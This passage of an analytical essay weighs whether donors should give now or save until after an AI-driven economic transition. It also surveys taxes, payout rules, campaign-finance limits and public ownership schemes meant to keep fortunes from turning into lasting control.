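The two reasons to wait, investment growth and cheaper research, multiply each other. Suppose a study costs $5 million now, nearly all of it in salaries, and AI later cuts the cost to $50,000. A donor with $1 million can pay for a fifth of a study today. If the money first grows tenfold, it pays for 200 studies, a thousand times as many. MacAskill and Davidson also expect that donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions will find bargains for a time. But other donors would be buying the same cheap research,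 and the two-hundredth study is worth less than the first.

They don't regard the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending. Reich starts from similar premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. If AGI brings abundance in 10 or 20 years, Reich argues, fewer causes will need charitable money afterwards, so donors who expect this should hurry. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss this possibility, along with the risks that new money will crowd out these donors' money and that overspending will attract grifters.

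### A larger pool of givers

Manifund's main objection to waiting is that total giving will grow faster than any investment. Many future donors hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies that they cannot yet easily sell, and have promised to give much of the money away. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are about to start giving will have grown to $1 trillion, because it is in the same shares. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1 percent of the total.

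The tenfold return doesn't change this result because it multiplies the donor's money and everyone else's alike. To supply half of the later pool, the donor would have to turn $1 billion into $1 trillion while everyone else's money grew only tenfold.

The $100 billion figure is on the high side. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and was the other speaker in the Asterisk conversation, puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion. He thinks spending about 10 percent of that a year, or $40 billion, isn't a crazy assumption, but he stresses how uncertain both numbers are. At the 1.5 percent rate Reich describes, spending would be only $6 billion a year.

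| | Others' yearly giving at today's valuations | After tenfold growth | Share supplied by a $10 billion gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Berger's rough figure | $40 billion | $400 billion | 2.4% |
| Reich's historical rate | $6 billion | $60 billion | 14% |

All three shares are far below one half, so the objection holds even with a large error in the forecast. But the example compares two different pools of money. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so $1 billion can be half of the funding only in a small field such as AI safety. The later money will go to cancer research, museums and much else. If a tenth of Manifund's trillion went to the donor's field, the $10 billion would be about 9 percent of that field's funding.

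Manifund also assumes that a donor's effect is proportional to their share of the funding. This fits a contest, such as an election or a fight over an AI company's published rules, because a rival's extra dollar cancels some of yours. It fits research less well. A vaccine that costs $1 billion to develop works equally well whether other donors spent $2 billion that year or a trillion, although with more donors, someone else might have paid for it. The objection is therefore strongest against donors whose goals are popular with other AI donors, because they could count on someone else to pay later.

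### The saver's share after the transition

Manifund's objection applies even more strongly to people who keep their money until after the transition. Most of the world's wealth will pass through the transition simply because its owners have no plans to spend it, and a saver with $1 million holds two billionths of world wealth. Very little money currently goes into influencing how companies build AGI. If the total were $10 billion, $1 million would be a ten-thousandth of it, a share 50,000 times larger. By this reasoning, savings kept until after the transition would be too small a share of world wealth to have much influence.

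The reply is that most owners will not be competing for the same thing. People spend perhaps 3 percent of their income on broadly altruistic causes, and only a tiny part of that on impartial causes, which count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. Suppose that after the transition owners devote only a tenth of their wealth to deciding how humanity uses its resources in the long run. Someone who devotes all their wealth to this would have influence equal to ten times their wealth share, or twenty billionths instead of two. If owners devote only 3 percent, the multiple is about 33.

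Trade could increase the influence of wealth saved until after the transition. An owner who cares mostly about life on Earth might sell a claim to distant star systems cheaply to someone who wants to use them well. Owners who save would also grow richer relative to those who spend.

However, the 3 percent figure counts only altruists. Governments, churches and families who want a monument also compete over the long-run use of resources, and a buyer would still have to persuade an owner who does nothing with a star system to sell it. A multiple of ten is plausible, but it is based on how people spend money now, when nobody can buy a star system. The saver's share could also be confiscated before it can be spent.

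### Survival against steering

A commenter on the forum where Carol N (2026) reposted Manifund's essay quotes Zvi Mowshowitz calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. He argues that if they wait, either everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well and good causes will have plenty of money. He accepts hedging, and saving for one's own use, but objects that investing in AI to give more later may speed up the danger. That effect is probably small for a single donor, because the leading AI companies have had little trouble raising money from others.

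Carol N traced the disagreement to how much good futures differ in value. In her account, MacAskill thinks they differ so much that aiming for the best future is worth far more than preventing extinction. If so, a donor who waits loses less by not funding work on extinction risk, and may see better how to steer the future once the intelligence explosion has begun. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) claims that a truly good future is a narrow target and that even an abundant future could be a moral catastrophe.

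How much this matters can be worked out roughly. Suppose an extra $10 billion spent on AI safety now would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Then $1 million would cut it by one in a million. Let v be the value of a typical future in which humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best one. Giving $1 million now adds a millionth of v. Saving it, with the tenfold multiple above, lets the donor move twenty billionths of all resources from typical use to best use, which adds 0.00000002 × (1 − v). Giving now is therefore better by a factor of

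50 × v / (1 − v)

| Value of a typical surviving future, compared with the best | Value of giving now, compared with saving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 times |
| 10% | 5.6 times |
| 2% | about equal |
| 0.5% | a quarter |

On these numbers, saving is better only if surviving is worth less than about 2 percent of the best outcome. If the donor's investments also outgrow world wealth tenfold, the break-even point rises to about 17 percent, so MacAskill's expectations about returns and about the value of the future both favor saving. The calculation ignores the chance that humanity dies out before the donor can spend the money, which biases it toward saving. The one-point effect of $10 billion is also a guess. If the true effect were a tenth as large, the break-even point would be 17 percent even without the extra growth.

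MacAskill's published view is milder than the one Carol N attributes to him. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive is about as high a priority as ensuring survival, because the problem is larger and more neglected but probably harder to make progress on. Money spent now can steer values as well as prevent extinction, for instance by paying people to argue for better rules for AI models. To justify waiting, a donor who believes in the narrow target still needs a reason to think that steering will be easier later.

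### When the chance to influence ends

Manifund thinks donors should spend while people still have power. MacAskill suggested that a donor might eventually hand the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Manifund thinks that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The plan is partly circular, since some of the research the money would buy is meant to make AI trustworthy enough to do that research. Human staff could check the AI's work at first, but then hiring would again limit the work, which the plan was supposed to prevent.

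Some chances to influence AI may end early. James Tillman argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the rules companies now write for their models could carry over to far more capable ones. According to Forethought's *Our research*, the causes he identifies are training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. If he is right, a donor who waits for the intelligence explosion may be too late to shape some of the rules that matter most during it.

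Other questions will stay open for longer. Another Forethought paper estimates about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 percent chance that it enables a decisive advantage. On those estimates, somebody who wants to influence who owns the solar system can wait longer than somebody who wants to change how AI models treat their users.

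Manifund's example of something urgent to buy, election campaigning, is less convincing because campaigning has had little measurable effect in general elections, though primaries offer a donor better odds. Manifund notes that Americans will spend $20 billion on the 2026 elections and probably much more in 2028, and that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during the intelligence explosion.

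### Whether organizations can grow quickly

MacAskill divides philanthropic money into three kinds: ordinary donations, investments that will fund later donations, and spending now that lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial moment. He thinks the third will often look best, and that opportunities worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year already exist. Manifund agrees but thinks ordinary donations have much the same effect. They give donors practice and start organizations, which then need time to find out what works and earn trust.

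Suppose an organization can at best double its useful budget each year. If it starts with $10 million today, it could put $160 million to good use four years from now. An organization that opens then could use only $10 million at first, however much its founder had saved. If AI labor works as MacAskill and Davidson hope, the newcomer might be able to use $160 million almost at once, and the head start would be worth little. But MacAskill said the whole argument might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on learning from real events in sequence, which more thinking can't speed up.

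Berger's $40 billion a year is roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and he thinks building that much capacity would be a very big challenge. Some projects also have physical steps that take years, such as pilot factories and experiments in growing crops under nuclear winter conditions, two examples mentioned by a commenter on the forum. The commenter wants such work finished well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

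Manifund cites MacKenzie Scott, who received a fortune in Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, as a donor who went quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones. It doubts that this works well but gives no evidence that her grants did badly. It also proposes that donors put $100 million into its own grant program, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

### Donors who change their minds

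A donor who waits may lose the desire to give, or may want to give to something else. MacAskill and Davidson call this value drift. If a donor has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning their original aims, the chance that they still hold them after ten years is about 60 percent. A tenfold return is then worth sixfold on average, but an ordinary return of 5 percent a year brings no gain (1.63 × 0.6 is about 0.98). Drift would have to reach about 21 percent a year to cancel a tenfold return over ten years.

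Sudden riches might well cause drift that fast. A young employee who promised to give away shares worth $1 million may think differently once the shares are worth $50 million. The change could also be an improvement. Someone who learns that their favorite charity does harm ought to stop supporting it, and part of the case for waiting is that donors will know more later.

MacAskill and Davidson discuss how donors could bind themselves by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. The foundation could keep the money invested, so donors would not have to give up the expected returns. But American private foundations must usually pay out 5 percent a year, which over three and a half years would release more than three times as much as MacAskill suggests in his draft.

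A donor-advised fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year. The donor gives money to a charity that invests it, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants whenever they like. Reich calls these funds a scandal because the manager earns fees for as long as the money stays in the fund. Berger is less troubled and thinks they pay out around 20 percent a year on average, though Reich replies that nobody publishes figures for individual funds. The money can go only to charities, which may not campaign for candidates, so the donor gives up some of the most direct kinds of political influence.

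The written constitution can also become outdated, a problem MacAskill described years earlier in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. His example was ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London that dates from the early seventeenth century, when many Scots there were poor immigrants. Its purpose makes less sense four hundred years later. An intelligence explosion might make a charity's purpose obsolete in four years. A broader purpose would avoid this, but it would leave more decisions to trustees, whose values can drift.

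Small donors have less reason to wait, as MacAskill and Davidson accept, because they can spend their whole budget on good projects without running into a shortage of staff. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on LessWrong, argues that very large funders are good at giving further money to organizations that have proved themselves but struggle to judge new ones. A person who gives $50,000 to start a project might therefore be the reason it exists when a foundation with billions looks for projects to expand. Most new projects will fail, and another small donor might have funded the successful ones anyway, but the foundation can't expand a project that nobody started before the explosion.

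## Rules that limit how far money becomes lasting control

Donors can choose when to spend their money only because the law lets them, and legislators could narrow that choice. Taxes on capital and inheritance would shrink a fortune's share of all wealth. Minimum spending rules would stop funds that delay spending from growing faster than everyone else's wealth. Limits on campaign money and lobbying would make a fortune less useful in politics, and wider ownership of capital would give other people bargaining power.

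### Taxing the share

Trammell and Patel think full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings as an incentive to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages. Like Piketty, they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital.

A wealth tax must have a rate that rises with wealth to stop a fast-growing fortune from taking a larger share of the total. If everyone pays 3 percent of their wealth a year, a fortune that was growing five percentage points a year faster than the rest will keep doing so. With a rising rate, its share stops growing once its owner pays about five points more than the average.

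Many economists prefer to tax consumption. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying on consumption taxes while AI is displacing workers. In their model, a high enough consumption tax could bring everyone's consumption close to equal.

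But ownership can be very unequal even when consumption is equal. Suppose the rich earn 12 percent on their wealth, everyone else earns 10 percent, and both groups spend 2 percent of their wealth a year. Their fortunes then grow at 10 and 8 percent. A flat consumption tax reduces what both groups can buy but doesn't change these growth rates, so the ratio between the fortunes still doubles about every 38 years. Handing out the revenue equally slows this divergence, because people with little wealth get something to save. Trammell and Patel conclude that if large investors earn higher returns, capital still ends up completely concentrated. This problem doesn't arise in Korinek and Lockwood's model, where everyone earns the same return.

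Rich people who expect a later government to cut a progressive consumption tax can postpone their spending until it does, and keep their shares and votes in the meantime.

Korinek and Lockwood also think consumption taxes would eventually fail, because owners who already have everything they want would reinvest nearly all their income. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax capital directly, at people's discount rate for the future, about 4 percent a year. That rate balances current consumption against growth, and they did not design it to limit anyone's share.

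Taxing inheritances would reduce saving by less than taxing the living. Trammell and Patel note that people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and that about half of what people leave is money they had expected to live to spend. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. The tax would do little to limit the wealth of an owner who lived for centuries.

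Taxes on land and other natural resources don't slow growth or drive anything abroad, but they can't raise enough to stop concentration. A tax can't take more than the resource earns, because nobody would want to own an acre that rents for $100 a year if the tax were $120. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, so a tax on them can raise at most that much. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that revenue from a tax on the use of AI software would shrink, because they expect software to become abundant and nearly all income to go to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on.

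### Investment that moves or never happens

An investor who dislikes a country's tax can't easily move a factory, but can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing capital in place and invests all the returns in the other country. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the capital after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or about seven months at a 100 percent return.

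Wear and obsolescence speed this up. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, those left behind in the high-tax country would lose about half their value in two years. Factories that don't need workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But Switzerland is small, whereas a haven full of factories that build more factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their promises.

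Countries that import AI can't capture foreigners' profits by taxing their own residents' wealth. In Wossnig's simulation, only a levy collected where the AI is used, such as a tax on license fees paid abroad, reaches those profits.

Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and others that would be harder to escape than a capital tax. Governments would agree to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits and share the revenue among citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so they would have less to hide. But the scheme requires the same international agreement as a capital tax.

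Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that even a worldwide tax on capital would fail to help workers. Suppose savers require a 5 percent return after tax, and governments take half of all returns. Investors will then build only machines that earn at least 10 percent. Machines that would have earned 7 percent don't get built, and the people who would have worked with them earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment the tax prevents.

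This is a serious objection during the transition, when people still live on wages. After full automation there would be hardly any wages to lose, though Trammell and Patel accept that growth would slow more than it would today, because it would depend directly on saving. Slower growth makes everyone poorer than they would have been, but it doesn't by itself change anyone's share. A country mainly concerned with preventing concentrated influence might accept slower growth if its rivals did too.

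### Making patient funds spend

Trammell and Patel expect the 5 percent payout rule for American private foundations to become almost meaningless, because returns under full automation would probably be many times higher. How much the rule weakens depends on how much other owners spend, which the table assumes is a fifth of their investment income.

| Return on investments | Foundation's growth | Other owners' growth | Foundation's share |
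|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4% | Halves in about 18 years |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | Stays the same |
| 100% | 95% | 80% | Doubles in about 9 years |

A rule that required foundations to spend a fraction of their returns would remain effective at any growth rate. It would still not cover donor-advised funds or the OpenAI Foundation, which are also outside the current payout rule.

Trammell and Patel suggest extending minimum spending rules to individuals, so that the wealth of unusually heavy savers could not outgrow everyone else's. If the state confiscated any shortfall, the rule would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above some level. They think it might be easier to pass because nobody would have to call it a tax. They also warn that owners might choose spending that works like investment, such as research.

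Owners could also spend the money on politics. Someone with $100 billion who was required to spend 10 percent a year would spend $10 billion in the first year, about 50 times what the two AI networks together had raised by the autumn of 2026. A spending rule would keep fortunes from lasting, as the rule against perpetuities did for family trusts, but it might increase their owners' influence in the meantime.

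### Limits on campaign money

Contribution limits and lobbying rules try to reduce the political influence a fortune can buy without reducing the fortune itself. Since 1976, the US Supreme Court has let Congress cap donations to candidates but not independent spending. In 1981 it struck down a cap on donations to ballot measure committees, so California could not simply have limited what Sergey Brin gave to defeat its billionaire tax.

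Public financing avoids this problem by adding money instead of restricting it. New York City, for example, adds $8 to each dollar of a resident's small donation, so a $50 gift becomes $450. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *4 underfunded strategies to lift the working class and strengthen democracy* argues that such programs produce candidates who owe less to the wealthy. Philanthropists gave $78 million to campaign-finance reform in 2023, which was 1.4 percent of their giving to democracy causes and less than a quarter of what opponents of California's tax raised for one election. Much of the $78 million paid for research on who donates.

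Limits on campaign spending would also miss the most reliable ways of turning money into influence. General-election campaigning changes few votes, while lobbying on narrow provisions brings high returns and two weeks of economics lessons seem to have changed how judges ruled. A legislature can require lobbyists to disclose their meetings, but a ban on paying for seminars, think tanks and professorships would also silence independent scholars. Spending limits might do more good if AI political persuasion became as effective in real campaigns as it has been in experiments, because they would then limit how many persuasive conversations a campaign could pay for.

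### Who controls the capital

Governments could strengthen ordinary citizens instead of restricting the rich. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives those citizens.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | What it leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Nothing, since owners decide whether to give |
| Basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | Raising the money and paying it out every year |
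| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, which also decide who runs the fund | Holding the shares, voting them and paying out the dividends |
| Basic capital | Their own shares, with the dividends and perhaps the votes | Handing out the shares and enforcing ownership |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can shut down themselves | Installing the switches and tolerating their use |

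Philanthropy could in theory support everyone indefinitely, if rich people cooperated only with others who gave. But a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

A basic income gives citizens money without changing who owns the capital. Its value also depends on how fast the payments grow. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. If payments start at 20 percent of capital income and grow 10 percent a year while capital income grows 20 percent, they fall to about 8 percent of capital income after ten years. Recipients might not object, since their payments would have more than doubled.

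A sovereign wealth fund avoids this problem because its dividends rise with profits. Alaska's fund pays residents in cash, and Norway's helps pay for public services. The fund can also vote as one large shareholder, so it may control companies more effectively than millions of people with a few shares each. But an official casts those votes, and shares don't always bring control, as the founders' special share in Anthropic shows.

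Basic capital would give people assets of their own, with no official in between. Growiec and colleagues think it would reduce inequality only if people could neither sell their holdings nor accumulate other people's. Russia's voucher program lacked these limits. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell. Many sold theirs cheaply, and insiders and investors built up large stakes.

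A ban on selling takes away some of the control that ownership should give. Trammell and Ho ask why the state shouldn't pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. They answer that people might save too little because they are used to a world where they could always work. Widely held capital might also protect people who own none, as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership protected people without guns. A state could also invest in private companies that small savers can't reach.

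Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up wealth funds and basic capital before the transition, as insurance. The public loses little if AI companies turn out to be worth little, but if they turn out to be worth most of the economy, the public already owns part of them and the government needs less money from taxes that discourage investment.

### The case for leaving large fortunes alone

All of these rules except philanthropy need a strong state, and a state that can tax away any fortune can also punish its critics. If it took all the income from capital and paid it out equally, nobody would be poor, but everyone would depend on the officials who sent the payments. Trammell and Patel accept that redistributing income alone would not be enough. They think the main reason to keep private property after automation is to spread power, so they want to redistribute the capital itself.

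John McGinnis, a constitutional law professor at Northwestern, defends large fortunes in his 2026 book *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*. According to Northwestern Pritzker Law, he argues that equal influence is a fantasy because journalists, academics, entertainers and civil servants already have more than their share and tend to agree with one another. He says the rich disagree more among themselves and can pay for alternatives, such as the Federalist Society or charter schools. He told City Journal that wealth makes people independent enough to speak up for those who have no voice. A favorable Kirk Center review emphasizes his claim that the greater danger is a growing system of public transfers, which gives every organized group something to fight over.

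The point about transfers would matter more after the transition, when most people might live on them. Whoever controlled the payments would control nearly everyone's income. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic also supports the point about independence, because a private company was able to refuse the government and take it to court.

But McGinnis's argument also depends on the rich being a changing group that keeps bringing in new ideas, and Trammell and Patel expect that turnover to end after full automation. A fixed group of owners would be much closer to an oligarchy, which McGinnis says the American rich are not.

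His argument also doesn't require enormous fortunes. He told City Journal that by "the rich" he means people with at least $50 million. The $16.1 trillion that *Forbes*'s billionaires held in 2025 could be divided into 322,000 fortunes of that size. A tax only on wealth above $50 million would leave many people able to fund dissent independently, though a cause that needed billions would have to persuade many of them or ask the state.

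### Passing the rules and keeping them

Rich people can block these rules most easily while legislators or voters are still considering them. In California they helped defeat a wealth tax in 2026 and paid for a constitutional ban on new ones.

Rules that limit wealth can also be undone later. In the early twentieth century, the United States adopted steeply progressive income and estate taxes and heavy corporate taxes. Saez and Zucman (2019) credit these taxes with a large and lasting fall in the concentration of wealth, which reversed after the taxes became less progressive. Two world wars and a depression happened in the same period, so taxes may explain only part of the fall. In a separate essay, Saez and Zucman list Germany, France, Denmark, Sweden, Austria, Finland and Luxembourg among the countries that have had progressive wealth taxes, and say that only Norway, Spain and Switzerland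 still have them.

Money is better at stopping changes than at making them, so a rule is safer if it keeps working without further legislation. A basic income tied by law to capital income would grow along with it unless opponents passed a new law, whereas a fixed payment would shrink relative to capital income unless supporters passed one. This protection is only partial, because Congress sometimes passes laws that favor wealthy families, such as those that raised the tax exemption for dynasty trusts.
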